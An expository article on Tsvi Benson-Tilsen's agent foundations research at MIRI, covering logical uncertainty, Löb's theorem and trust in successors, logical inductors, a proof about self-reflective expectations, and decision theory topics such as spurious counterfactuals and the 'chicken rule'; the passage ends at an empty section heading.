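# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's agent foundations work on reflection and decision theory

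## The research programme and Benson-Tilsen's part in it

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical account of how agents reason and choose when they are part of the world they reason about. It developed in the mid-2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Researchers there expected machines to surpass human intelligence and doubted that anyone could make such machines safe without a principled understanding of how the machines reason. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, worked on the programme first as an outside collaborator and then on MIRI's staff. He posted much of his writing for it on MIRI's Agent Foundations Forum, a public site for unfinished technical work.

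The programme's agenda comes from Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which lists four problems under the heading of highly reliable agents. Such an agent needs a model of a world that contains the agent itself. It needs a decision theory, a rule for choosing an action based on its beliefs and goals. It has to reason about mathematics it has not finished working out. It also needs grounds for trusting a successor, or its own future self, whose reasoning it cannot work through in advance. Soares and Fallenstein call this last problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

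The best-known theory of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, leaves most of this out. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later statement of the programme's aims, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. They call such agents "dualistic". A real machine, by contrast, is made of the same stuff as its surroundings. Benson-Tilsen writes in *Desiderata for decision theory* that if thinking too hard would overheat an agent's circuits, for example, the agent should take that into account and think less.

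MIRI did not expect to build anything directly from this work. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) describes the method as trying to design a safe system in theory, assuming a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and looking for obstacles that nobody knows how to overcome even with that much computing power. Two such obstacles shaped most of Benson-Tilsen's posts.

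### Logical uncertainty and coherent distributions

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth is fixed by logic but which the reasoner has not yet worked out. For example, the definition of pi settles whether its trillionth decimal digit is a 5, but a confidence of one in ten seems right for someone who has not computed the digit. Uncertainty about a die roll is different because it comes from a lack of information about the world.

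Ordinary probability theory has trouble with it. Take a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A coherent distribution over T is a function P that gives each sentence of the theory's language a number between 0 and 1, subject to two conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.

A coherent P can assign probabilities between 0 and 1 only to sentences that T neither proves nor refutes. If T is consistent and proves no falsehoods about proofs, "T is consistent" is one such sentence, so P may give it 0.7 and its negation 0.3. But T either proves or refutes "the trillionth digit of pi is a 5", so P must give that sentence 1 or 0, however long the proof. Soares describes this by saying that coherence implies logical omniscience.

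One reviewer objected that the problem was with coherence, not with probability as such. Soares agreed, but replied that a distribution that treats "φ" and "not φ" as unrelated labels would not help in reasoning about logic. The task was therefore to weaken coherence without abandoning it.

A further difficulty is that no algorithm can compute a coherent distribution over a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. Benson-Tilsen gives a short argument for this in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post presenting joint results with fellow mathematician Sam Eisenstat. Suppose an algorithm could compute P(φ) to any precision. We could then run it on each sentence until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. Provable sentences have probability 1, so the estimate would rule out 0 for them, and refutable sentences have probability 0, so it would rule out 1. This would separate the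 provable sentences from the refutable ones, which logicians have long known no algorithm can do.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The other obstacle concerns self-trust, a reasoner's confidence that its own present or future judgements are accurate. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ". Self-trust for T would mean proving □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every φ. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that T can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ, in which case the implication is useless.

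The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. If T proves □φ → φ, then T with "not φ" added as an axiom proves "not □φ", meaning that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

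Suppose an agent A acts only on what it can prove in T, and is considering building a successor, B, to run a chemical plant. B will use the same proof system and will open a valve only after finding a proof in T that opening it is safe. A can read B's code, so A can prove that if B opens valve 7, then T proves "opening valve 7 is safe". To conclude that opening valve 7 really is safe, A needs □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem A has this only if it can already prove that valve 7 is safe to open. A would have to check each of B's possible actions beforehand, even though the point of building B was to leave such thinking to B. The same difficulty arises if B is A itself at a later time.

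Giving A a stronger system than B's partly solves the problem. If A's system is T plus the axiom □φ → φ for every φ, A can trust a successor that uses T. That successor can trust only agents with a still weaker system, so the systems weaken with each generation. One reviewer suggested adding enough of these axioms to cover any finite number of generations. Soares answered that this helps in a sense but treats a symptom. MIRI was interested in the problem because the best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, not because it had arithmetical agents ready to run. Adding enough axioms for many generations does not explain why those models fail.

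### Why use logic at all?

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, commissioned the reviews in 2016, asking twelve anonymous readers to assess three MIRI papers. Several doubted that the obstacle mattered. One internal reviewer thought it was probably not a problem for a probabilistic reasoner that judged its own reliability on the kind of evidence humans use. Another expected real agents to reason heuristically, using logic when it is useful, and not to work by proving theorems.

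Soares agreed with much of this. He wrote that advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". His case for logic was that any general intelligence will have to manage uncertainty about things it could deduce in principle but has not had time to deduce, including what long-running programs, such as its own, will output. Logic is the tool mathematicians already have for stating and manipulating claims like "this program outputs 7". Probabilities over logical sentences were therefore the simplest setting for studying the problem, and MIRI would have welcomed a better one. He replied to the point about heuristics that if a heuristic approximates something that would not work, the heuristic probably will not work well either.

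That last reply is weaker than it looks because, as Soares himself observed, humans trust themselves tolerably well without any theory of how they do it. He concluded that someone should turn the intuition about humans into mathematics. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human system without principled understanding, and how far basic research could change which kind of system came first. Löb's theorem cannot settle either question, but it does provide a test case, because a theory of probabilistic reasoning that lets a reasoner trust itself must somehow get around the theorem.

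### Logical inductors

MIRI's main answer was the logical inductor, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues defined in *Logical Induction* (2016). It came out of two earlier attempts. One assigned probabilities that respected known logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never summed to more than 1. The other picked up statistical patterns, such as the even spread of the digits of pi. According to Soares, neither algorithm was very interesting alone, but the simple ways of getting each property surprisingly did not work together.

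The new definition gets both from a single condition, stated in terms of a market. Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence, and that price serves as the sentence's probability for the day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem-prover works through the consequences of T, publishing a few more each day. The traders are all the efficient programs that place orders based on the prices, where "efficient" means that a program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

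Many sentences stay unsettled for a long time, so the definition uses the value of a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that respects the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable procedure for setting prices that no efficient trader exploits.

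Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for "this digit of pi is a 5" on one remote digit after another. A trader could sell a share, wait for the theorem-prover to settle the digit, and then sell a share on the next. If one digit in ten is a 5, the trader receives 30 cents per share and pays out 10 on average, so the profits grow without limit while the risk of loss stays bounded. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploited this way, so they have to move towards 10 cents long before anyone computes the digits. The same reasoning constrains the prices of logically related sentences. If φ and "not φ" each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of 20 cents' profit.

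Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that such a procedure exists. Their algorithm runs through the possible traders, caps what each can lose, adds up their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. It is far too slow to be practical, but this mattered little for their purpose, since the older theories of ideal induction were not computable at all and did not address mathematical conjectures. One of the paper's theorems concerns self-trust, which avoids the usual paradoxes by requiring accuracy only in the limit and to within small margins.

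### Benson-Tilsen's record and posts

Benson-Tilsen earned a degree in mathematics with honours at the University of Chicago and entered the doctoral programme in logic and the methodology of science at Berkeley. MIRI's *Our Team* page lists him as on leave from that programme and gives June 2017 as the date he joined as a full-time researcher, after his work on *Logical Induction*. The same page lists Garrabrant as the paper's primary author. The other four names follow in alphabetical order, so Benson-Tilsen's place as second author doesn't indicate his share of the work. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists him with Eisenstat, Demski and Marcello Herreshoff as the four new researchers whose arrival had helped shift its priorities. That same month, the five authors published another paper on the subject, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

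He stayed about seven years. *MIRI updates* announced that the Agent Foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave the institute at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Benson-Tilsen moved to different work after concluding, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, that he was not smart enough to solve the problem and that nobody else was yet. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), works to advance human germline engineering.

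Benson-Tilsen wrote nearly all of the forum posts before he joined the staff. Two proofs date from late 2015. The decision theory material dates from between September 2016, when *Logical Induction* appeared, and March 2017. The forum's numbering shows the order of the posts.

- **By 9 December 2015:** *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. Can a formula define a coherent distribution that is right about the probabilities that very formula assigns? MIRI counts this among Eisenstat's work too.
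- **10 December 2015:** a proof about expectations. Can a reasoner's expected value for its own expectation of a quantity always equal that expectation, and can the reasoner be certain that this holds?
- **Late 2016 or early 2017:** *Notation for induction and decision theory*, a reference sheet for using logical inductors as models of limited reasoners. The forum could not display its tables, so he published it separately.
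- **Late 2016 or early 2017:** *Desiderata for decision theory*. What is decision theory for, and what would count as progress in it?
- **Late 2016 or early 2017:** *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*. Can an agent learn what would follow from each of its possible actions by studying what happened to earlier, similar agents? "Garrabrant inductor" is the forum's name for a logical inductor, and Benson-Tilsen credits the ideas to Garrabrant, himself "and possibly others".
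- **Late 2016 or early 2017:** *Open problem: thin logical priors*. How can an agent learn mathematical facts without coming into conflict with its earlier, more ignorant self? He credits a conversation with Jessica Taylor, another author of *Logical Induction*, for the crisper form of the problem and for its name.
- **8 March 2017:** *Index of some decision theory posts*, a guide to the material. Its forum number is lower than those of the posts it lists, so he probably began it before them. He later widened it into an index of decision theory research on the forum in general, and a title's appearance there does not mean that he wrote it.

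## Proof that a reasoner can be right about its own expectations

In December 2015, Benson-Tilsen answered a question from Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked with MIRI on how a reasoner can describe its own beliefs. In 2013, Christiano and three co-authors had shown that a reasoner's beliefs about its own probabilities can be almost perfectly accurate, but such a reasoner cannot be certain that they are. Christiano asked whether a weaker kind of accuracy, about expected values, would avoid this problem. Benson-Tilsen proved that it does, at least for some quantities.

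### Probabilistic reflection

In 1936 Alfred Tarski showed that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the language's true sentences. With such a formula one could write a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is false. A standard response treats the liar sentence as neither true nor false. In an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász object that many harmless statements then become undefined too. Their paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) instead gives the language a symbol for its own probabilities.

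Let P be a coherent distribution over a theory T whose language includes a symbol for P. P(φ) is the probability that the distribution actually assigns to φ. P(⌜φ⌝) is the theory's own term for that number, where ⌜φ⌝ is a code number standing for the sentence φ. Ideally, for all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No P can satisfy this, as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains. Take a sentence G that T proves equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) < 1, then P gives probability 1 to the statement P(⌜G⌝) < 1, which is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then by the same equivalence P gives probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, and the "if" half of the condition implies that P(G) < 1.

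The four authors therefore kept only the other half:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Under probabilistic reflection, the distribution P is certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but it may be unsure of their exact values. For example, let L be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜L⌝) < 0.7. If P(L) were 0.8, P would be certain that P(⌜L⌝) is above 0.7, and therefore that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. If P(L) were 0.6, the same reasoning would make it 1. Every value except 0.7 leads to a contradiction in this way, so P(L) must be 0.7. P is then certain that P(⌜L⌝) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.699 and 0.701, and so on, but it assigns only 70% probability to P(⌜L⌝) being less than 0.7.

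### Why it cannot be certain of this

Let R be the statement, in the theory's own language, that P is coherent and satisfies probabilistic reflection. Suppose P does satisfy it. Then the earlier sentence G, which is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, must have probability 1, because any lower probability would lead to a contradiction.

Suppose that R and G are both true. Since G is true, P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1. By R, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1, and hence to G. So P(⌜G⌝) is 1, which contradicts G. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that R and G are not both true. Since G has probability 1, R has probability 0.

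A distribution with this property must therefore be certain that it is not both coherent and reflective. The 2013 paper had ruled out only probability 1 for its reflection principle. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the same forum, rules out any positive probability for R. Its author had hoped for a system that gave its own reflection principle some probability, so that it could gain more reflective power by repeatedly conditioning on the principle. According to the post, a distribution can be certain that it is coherent and reflective if it isn't actually reflective.

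A commenter on the post asked whether allowing a small fixed error would help. The person who replied did not remember the details, but said Christiano seemed to have a proof that it would not help if the error is small enough and the principle covers every sentence at once.

The philosophers Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb later found a similar divide in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022). They set out basic laws for a probability symbol that can apply to sentences about itself, including a rule that gives probability 1 to anything provable. They show that the system becomes inconsistent if it also has the axiom that whenever φ has probability 1, the sentence "φ has probability 1" has probability 1 too. They note that this principle might still be true of some distribution. Making it an axiom causes the inconsistency because the rule then gives probability 1 to its consequences.

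### Expectation-reflection

Christiano's weaker condition concerns expected values. If φ defines a quantity, such as the fraction of a program's outputs that are even, let E[φ] be the reasoner's expected value for it. Expectation-reflection requires

E[⌜E[φ]⌝] = E[φ].

The inner E is the reasoner's symbol for its own expectations. In words, the reasoner's expected value for its own expectation of φ must equal that expectation.

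Suppose E[φ] is 0.5. Probabilistic reflection would require the reasoner to be certain that E[φ] lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Expectation-reflection would allow errors in the reasoner's beliefs about E[φ] as long as they balance out. The reasoner could give a 50% chance to 0.4 and a 50% chance to 0.6, which average 0.5, but not equal chances to 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.6.

This blocks the liar argument at its first step, because a reasoner whose probability for a sentence is below 1 no longer has to be certain that the probability is below 1. The sentence L, equivalent to P(⌜L⌝) < 0.7, also no longer has to have probability 0.7. The reasoner could give L probability 0.6 and assign a 60% chance to P(⌜L⌝) being 0.5, which would make L true, and a 40% chance to its being 0.75, which would make L false. The expected value of P(⌜L⌝) is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, as the condition requires.

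### The setting of the proof

Benson-Tilsen works directly with expectations, which keeps the statements about reflection short. Each of his quantities is a formula that, provably in T, defines exactly one real number between two particular rational bounds. Without the bounds, a quantity could be larger than every rational number in some completions of T, and its average might not exist.

An expectation over T is a function that assigns a number to each such quantity. It must stay within the bounds that T proves, and the expectation of a sum must be the sum of the expectations. Benson-Tilsen proves that these functions correspond exactly to coherent distributions. The probability of a sentence is the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Conversely, the expectation of a quantity is its average value over the complete, consistent extensions of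 T, weighted by their probabilities.

The theory T also needs to treat E[φ] as a quantity, so it has to prove bounds on it. Benson-Tilsen builds T in stages, starting from a theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with a symbol E added. Each stage adds the following rule. If the previous stage proves that φ lies between a and b, then E[φ] exists and lies between

a − (b − a)·2^⌜φ⌝ and b + (b − a)·2^⌜φ⌝.

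These bounds are extremely loose. If φ lay between 0 and 1 and its code number were only 3, E[φ] could be anything from −8 to 9. Functions that obey these bounds and add up correctly are called pseudo-expectations. Benson-Tilsen shows that T is consistent with E being any of them, and the last step of the proof relies on this result.

### The fixed point

Like the 2013 paper, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that match each point of a space with a set of points in that space. Roughly, the space must be compact and convex (a weighted average of any two points in the space is also in it). Each point's set must be convex and nonempty, and the matching must be preserved under limits. The theorem then guarantees that some point belongs to its own set.

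Here the points are expectations over T. Let refl be the sentence stating that E[⌜E[φ]⌝] = E[φ] wherever E is defined. An expectation is reflective if it satisfies refl. The first application of Kakutani's theorem shows that reflective expectations exist. The second must show that at least one of them also assigns probability 1 to refl.

For any expectation F, let d be its distance from the nearest reflective expectation. The distance between two expectations adds up their differences over all quantities, dividing each difference by (b − a)·2^⌜φ⌝ so that the total stays finite. The rule matches F with every expectation G that meets two conditions:

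- G[E[φ]] = F[φ] for every quantity φ, so that G expects E to behave like F;
- G gives refl a probability of at least 1 − d.

Suppose some G is matched with itself. By the first condition, G[E[φ]] = G[φ], so G is reflective. Its distance d from the reflective expectations is then 0, so by the second condition it gives refl a probability of 1. G is therefore right, on average, about its own expectations, and it is certain of this.

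The second condition could not require probability 1 from the start. If G assigned probability 1 to refl, its expected values for E[⌜E[φ]⌝] and E[φ] would be equal. Since G's expectations about E match F, F[E[φ]] would then equal F[φ], so F would have to be reflective already. Any other F would have no matching G, so Kakutani's theorem would not apply.

### Mixing two expectations

It remains to show that every F has at least one matching G. If F is reflective, interpreting E as F makes refl and every statement describing F's values true, so T is consistent with all of them together. Any complete extension of T that contains them then gives a suitable G.

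If F is not reflective, let H be the nearest reflective expectation, at distance d. One expectation, G_H, is certain that E behaves like H and certain of refl. Benson-Tilsen mixes it with another, G_J, which is certain that E behaves like some function J. The mixture gives weight 1 − d to G_H and d to G_J. This already gives refl a probability of at least 1 − d. To make the mixture expect E to behave like F, J has to satisfy

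(1 − d)·H[φ] + d·J[φ] = F[φ].

If a quantity between 0 and 1 has F = 0.5, H = 0.6 and d = 0.25, then J must be 0.2, because 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The mixture gives a 75% chance that the expectation is 0.6 and a 25% chance that it is 0.2.

If d is 0.1, J has a tenth of the weight and has to be −0.4, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.5. A genuine expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't be negative, but a pseudo-expectation can, so T has to allow pseudo-expectations. The mixture is still a genuine expectation over T, though it gives some probability to E having absurd values.

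The loose bounds are always wide enough. J differs from H by |F − H|/d. The distance d includes the term |F − H|/((b − a)·2^⌜φ⌝), so d is at least that large, and J differs from H by at most (b − a)·2^⌜φ⌝. T allows E to exceed its true bounds by exactly this amount.

The absurd values are needed only for expectations that are not reflective. Benson-Tilsen notes that the same argument can make the final expectation certain of any other statement that holds for all reflective expectations. One such statement is that E is a genuine expectation, which stays within the true bounds.

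### What the proof leaves open

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the expectation exists without giving a way to find it. No algorithm could compute it, because it corresponds to a coherent distribution. At best, it could be defined by a formula like the one in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. Benson-Tilsen thought it should be possible to combine the two results, so that the expectation would be right about the values given by its own definition. But he saw an obstacle in extending the proof that T allows every pseudo-expectation, and wrote that the step he needed might be false.

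He also did not know exactly which quantities the result covers. This matters for an agent because what happens in its world may depend on what it expects. The result covers a world that depends only on E's values for quantities from some finite stage of T's construction, provided that T can bound the outcome even when E is a pseudo-expectation. But if the world depends on all of E and behaves wildly when E is not a genuine expectation, T may be unable to prove any bounds on the outcome, and the proof would then not cover it.

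Benson-Tilsen presented the proof as unvetted. Eisenstat had found a significant gap in an earlier version.

He suggested that the result might help with self-verification, since an agent could satisfy a consistency condition and believe that it, or a similar agent, does so. The result would not be enough for the chemical plant, because trusting a successor requires a link between what the successor will believe and what is true. Expectation-reflection only relates a reasoner's expectations to its beliefs about those expectations, so a reasoner could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about which valves are safe.

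### Self-trust in logical inductors

The logical inductor, which MIRI published nine months later, provides such a link. It also satisfies a version of Benson-Tilsen's condition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if X₁, X₂, … is a sequence of quantities that an efficient program can list, then

E_n[X_n] ≈ E_n[⌜E_n[X_n]⌝],

where E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n and ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The inductor has to learn this pattern, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular quantity on any particular day. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) looks for a related law for procedures that estimate mathematical quantities from heuristic arguments, where a logical inductor relies on which methods have predicted well so far.

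The inductor's estimates of its own probabilities also become accurate to within a shrinking margin, which is closer to the stronger, probabilistic kind of reflection. For an endless series of sentences, each equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 70 cents", the inductor's prices approach 70 cents. If the price were clearly lower, traders would buy because they would know the sentence was true, and if it were clearly higher, they would sell. The price settles so close to 70 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. The 2013 distribution gives the same answer for L, but here an algorithm finds it.

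The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's future probabilities. Let f(n) be some later day, φ_n a sentence from an efficiently listed sequence, and p_n a probability. Roughly, the theorem is that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero". Suppose that the inductor now gives φ a probability of only 0.3, and gives a 20% chance to its later probability for φ being above 0.95. It must then give at least about 0.19 to φ being true and the later probability being that high, since 0.19 is 95% of 0.2. If it learned that it would later be more than 95% sure of φ, it would already be at least about 95% sure today.

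The exact statement avoids the sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p":

E_n[1(φ_n) · Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n · E_n[Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)].

Here 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is 0 if the later probability is at or below p_n and 1 if that probability is above p_n by more than a small margin. Ind rises continuously in between.

The gradual rise is necessary because of liar sentences. Let φ_n be equivalent to "on day f(n), the probability of φ_n will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ_n is false, so the inductor's probability for φ_n on that condition should be close to 0, and a theorem that required at least 0.5 would be wrong. With the gradual version, the inductor can trust its later probabilities in general and still recognise that they will be wrong for some paradoxes. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the inductor's probability for φ_n would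 be roughly 0.5 if conditioned only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5, but very low if conditioned on it being exactly 0.5.

Philosophers have studied a similar condition as a form of deference to experts. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) describes Total Trust, a principle from Dorst and colleagues. An agent totally trusts an expert about a quantity if, for any number t, the agent's estimate would be above t after learning that the expert's estimate is above t. For a logical inductor, the expert is the same inductor at a later time. Total Trust assumes that both agent and expert have coherent beliefs, which a logical inductor has only in the limit.

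Another result is related to Löb's theorem. A logical inductor working with Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain, from experience and without needing a proof, that no proof up to a given length ends in a contradiction. This length can grow as fast as any computable function, even if checking all the proofs would take far longer than the inductor has. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent with no limit on proof length never approaches 1, because the axioms do not settle the question.

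The self-trust theorem therefore gives a computable reasoner a good reason to rely on conclusions it hasn't yet reached. In the chemical plant example, it covers a successor that is the same inductor at a later date, but not one that works differently. It also doesn't specify how long the inductor must run before its trust is reliable, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the known bounds on convergence as poor. Benson-Tilsen's expectation can't be computed by any machine, but it has no such waiting period, because its equation holds exactly and it assigns probability 1 to refl for all the covered quantities at once.

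The inductor became the more widely used model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. But Garrabrant and colleagues did not design it to make decisions, or even to choose which questions to think about.

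## Choosing actions under logical uncertainty

To choose well, an agent has to compare the outcomes of its possible actions, including those it will not take. This is difficult for an agent that knows its own code, because the code may logically determine which action it takes, making the others logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for embedded agents has to make sense of these impossible cases.

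### Spurious proofs

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the code of its world, and it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic of statements like "if I take the $10, I get $10". Once it has a proof for each bill, it takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff, given that its algorithm follows that policy.

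In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. An agent that can prove it won't take the $10 can therefore prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it finds this proof first, it leaves the $10. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so researchers call it a spurious counterfactual.

The agent does not need any independent reason to avoid the $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows how Löb's theorem can produce the bad choice:

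1. The agent proves that taking the $5 pays $5.
2. Suppose arithmetic proves that the agent takes the $5. Then it also proves that the agent does not take the $10, and hence that taking the $10 pays nothing.
3. The agent finds that last proof, compares $5 with nothing, and takes the $5.
4. So arithmetic proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does.

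Step 3 works only if the agent knows that, in its search order, a proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, if one exists, comes before any proof that taking it pays something else. Without that condition, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy known as playing chicken with the universe. Before it considers payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If arithmetic proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof, because taking the action would make the proven statement false. The agent therefore can't derive a spurious counterfactual from a proof that it won't take an action.

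### What happens when the search order is known

Benson-Tilsen's report covers agents with a finite number of actions and an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement has a proof. The world is simple enough that the true payoff of every action can be proved in arithmetic. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that the oracle confirms the action provably leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

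The payoff the agent records for an action is always either the true one or the first one on the list. If arithmetic proves a false payoff as well as the true one, it also proves that the agent does not take the action. Every payoff is then provable, so the agent stops at the first one on the list and records it.

With two actions, and ignoring ties, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff on the better action's list is lower than both

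- the true payoff of the worse action, and
- the first payoff on the worse action's list.

For example, suppose the list for the $10 bill starts with $0 and the list for the $5 bill starts with $5. Since $0 is lower than $5 on both counts, the agent takes the $5. When there are more than two actions, comparing them in pairs identifies the one the agent takes.

Benson-Tilsen then asks which search orders guarantee the best action whatever the true payoffs are. A search order does so only if it starts every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol for infinity if there is no highest. This has the same effect as playing chicken. If arithmetic proved that the agent would not take an action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action and so would take it, contradicting the proof.

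Benson-Tilsen wasn't happy with the chicken rule, since the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It was also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. For probabilistic agents, the problem becomes how to condition on an event with probability 0. An agent could take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but this might only raise that probability to an infinitesimal. He saw the result as "some small evidence" that agents who know all the consequences of their beliefs cannot avoid limiting their self-knowledge, which was a reason to study agents who don't know them all.

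He later replaced the result with a more general theorem that doesn't require the agent to work through lists. Among agents that always reach a decision, the only ones that do best in every simple world are those that first apply the chicken rule to all their actions, one after another, and then take whichever action provably pays most.

The restriction to "simple" matters because playing chicken can itself mislead an agent. Suppose action 2 pays $5, and action 1 pays $10 unless arithmetic proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays nothing. No such proof exists for an agent that plays chicken, so action 1 would pay $10. But the agent can prove that it would take action 1 only as a result of the chicken rule, which requires such a proof to exist. It concludes that action 1 pays nothing, so it takes the $5.

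### What a decision theory should do

In *Desiderata for decision theory*, Benson-Tilsen describes using decision theory both to direct a reasoning process towards particular goals and to get autonomous agents to achieve goals reliably. He thought it plausible that safe AI would not need a deeper theory of decisions, since Christiano's approach, for example, would rely on amplified human judgement instead. But he thought it was worth starting on one because it might take a long time to develop. His main requirements for an agent are as follows.

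- It should do as well as any other agent in fair problems, where success depends only on what the agent does. It should also do well when thinking uses up time or memory, and should run a computation only if the likely improvement in its decision is worth the cost.
- It should avoid spurious counterfactuals. In his example, an agent believes that taking the $10 bill will bring bees, so it never takes the bill and never finds out that there are no bees.
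- It should not take potentially catastrophic actions just to gather information.
- It should take account of being part of the world. If an action crashes the machine and interrupts training, the training process never penalises that action. The worst outcomes are then missing from the data.
- It should account for logical dependencies, acting as though it controls whatever else in the world runs or reasons about its decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1,000. Benson-Tilsen wants the agent to leave the $1,000.
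- It should resist adversaries, including parts of its own reasoning that pursue other goals.
- It should be reflectively stable, with no incentive to change how it forms beliefs or chooses actions. He called this crucial, because an analysis of an agent stays useful only while its assumptions still hold.
- It should have accurate beliefs about what would follow from each of its actions. This is hard to formalize, but he suspected that many of the other problems reduce to it.

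He wrote that the second and third requirements are "in direct conflict". An agent can correct its belief about the bees only by taking the bill, but if it tests all its fears this way, it will eventually test one that is well-founded. The agent could estimate what the information is worth and explore only when the risk is justified, but that estimate may depend on the same bad reasoning that exploration is supposed to correct.

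Learning can also conflict with self-coordination. An agent should carry out plans made by its earlier self, but the earlier self had thought less and may have made a worse plan. Benson-Tilsen did not know when the later self should follow the earlier plan.

Cooperation raises a similar difficulty. Benson-Tilsen wanted agents to cooperate with cooperative agents but also to exploit those that can be exploited. AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, covers work on programs that play games after reading each other's code. Some of these programs look for proofs about the other player, and others simulate it. The interview also discusses how to avoid cooperating with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which a player could exploit without losing anything.

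Benson-Tilsen wrote in the post that it was not very important for an agent to handle exotic environments, such as ones with time travel or unlimited computing power. A reader disagreed, arguing that such environments might contain far more of what we value than ordinary ones do. An agent that was wrong about this, in either direction, could waste most of the value available, and the mistake might not show until the agent was very powerful.

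Others have since worked on parts of the list. On AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism, a modification of Bayesian decision theory for environments that can simulate the agent, and says it solves Newcomb's problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including AIXI's inventor Marcus Hutter, 2025) offers a framework for learning agents that are part of their environment.

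### Learning from previous agents

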